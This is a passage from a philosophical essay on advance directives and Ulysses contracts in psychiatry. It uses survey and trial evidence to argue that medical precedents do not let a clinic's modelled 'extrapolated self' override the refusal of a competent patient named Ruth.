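Vogelstein (2016), in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honoring only the desires she still has. If Margo no longer has her earlier wishes, ignoring them doesn't disrespect her autonomy. He considers the objection that people also make decisions in advance for periods of temporary incompetence. For example, a patient may refuse a blood transfusion before surgery, and we don't think her refusal lapses once she is under anesthesia.

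Some people with recurring mental illness write treatment plans for a time when they expect to object to treatment. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has twice become manic, emptied her bank account and quarreled with her children. While well, she writes that if she stops sleeping and starts spending wildly, her doctors should take her to the hospital and treat her even if she protests. Some call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Dutch law has recognized a version since 2008.

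Parfit's Russian also tried to bind a later self, but his middle-aged self had clear judgment and had changed his mind for good. The woman expects her judgment to fail for some weeks and then return. She has seen what she does when manic, whereas someone who fears dementia has to guess how they will behave. If she later thanks her doctors, her gratitude is better evidence than the gladness in Harman's examples, because the treatment will have restored the outlook from which she made the request rather than given her a new one that leads her to approve.

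In a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, 82% endorsed self-binding directives (Gergel and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The roughly 12% who rejected the directives also deserve attention, because a law that allows such agreements can lead families or doctors to press people into signing them.

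There is less evidence on whether these agreements work. Most trials have tested plans that record a patient's wishes without binding her to treatment. In *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis*, Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 569 people in England to make such a plan with their clinicians or to receive usual care. The compulsory admission rate was 18% with a plan and 20% with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness*, Tinland and colleagues (2022) studied 394 patients in France, some of whom had help writing their directives from people with experience of mental illness. The compulsory admission rate was 27% with this help and 40% without it.

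These results suggest that a well-supported plan can reduce coercion, but a binding agreement may be meant to bring about an early compulsory admission to prevent a worse crisis, so counting admissions would not show whether it had succeeded. It would be more useful to ask the patients, once they were well, whether their doctors had acted at the right time.

The hardest cases come early in an episode. The woman may have slept badly for three nights and booked an expensive holiday, yet still understand her options. If her doctors wait until she clearly lacks capacity, she may already have spent the money. If they act now, they overrule a competent woman, though her own earlier instruction gives them some justification. Ruth has never told the clinic to ignore her, so its staff lack even that.

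### Where Ruth's case differs

The medical cases differ from Ruth's in who is there to be consulted, and in why anyone looks beyond the person in the room.

| Case | Which self exists at the time | Which has more capacity | Who actually spoke | How connected they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manic Parkinson's patient | The man without stimulation, though the manic state can return | The man without stimulation | The man without stimulation | Closely, with shared memories but different judgment |
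| Margo | The present Margo | The earlier Margo | The earlier Margo, in an invented directive | Weakly |
| Dutch patient | The patient with advanced dementia | The earlier woman | Both, though the later remarks conflicted | Weakly |
| Patient with a psychiatric agreement | The ill patient, whose well state usually returns | The well patient | Both | Closely, across repeated episodes |
| Ruth and her extrapolated self | Ruth | The extrapolated self | Ruth | By resemblance only, since the extrapolated self has no mental life |

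The clinic can draw new examples from the column on capacity for its argument that the more capable self should prevail. Its staff could say that medicine favors the earlier Margo over the present one and the well patient over the manic one.

But doctors look to another state of a patient only when she is unable to decide in her present one, even if she would decide better in another. The woman with cancer is a good test of this threshold view of capacity. She might think a little faster with the stimulator off, but that would not entitle her doctors to overrule what she said with it on. Ruth is above the threshold, so her doctors have no reason to look to another state.

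Unlike Ruth's extrapolated self, which is only a prediction and has never spoken, the selves that overrule a patient in these cases have themselves lived and spoken. The Dutch woman wrote her request for her own reasons and could have torn it up the next day. The man with Parkinson's disease answered his doctors himself.

Connectedness does not help the clinic's case either. Weak connections are a reason to doubt Margo's directive, and close ones make the psychiatric agreement easier to defend. To justify treating the extrapolated self like the well patient, the clinic has to show that Ruth would recognize that self's outlook as her own, as a woman recovering from mania recognizes hers, but Ruth says she would not.

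Doctors sometimes rely on a hypothetical self. When a patient lacks capacity and has left no instructions, they may ask her family what she would choose if she could understand her situation. This is the nearest medical precedent for the clinic's model, but the family tries to reconstruct the patient's ordinary judgment, not improve on it, and does so only because she cannot answer. If Ruth were in a coma and needed an operation she had never discussed, a model of her ordinary judgment might help her sister decide. Her sister would already know Ruth's answer about enhancement, because Ruth gave it while she was competent.

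Medical rules, like our other habits of dealing with adults, may be a poor guide to a mind far more capable than any human's. But the clinic is asking for an exception to the rule that competent patients decide, and cases of patients who had lost competence do not support one.
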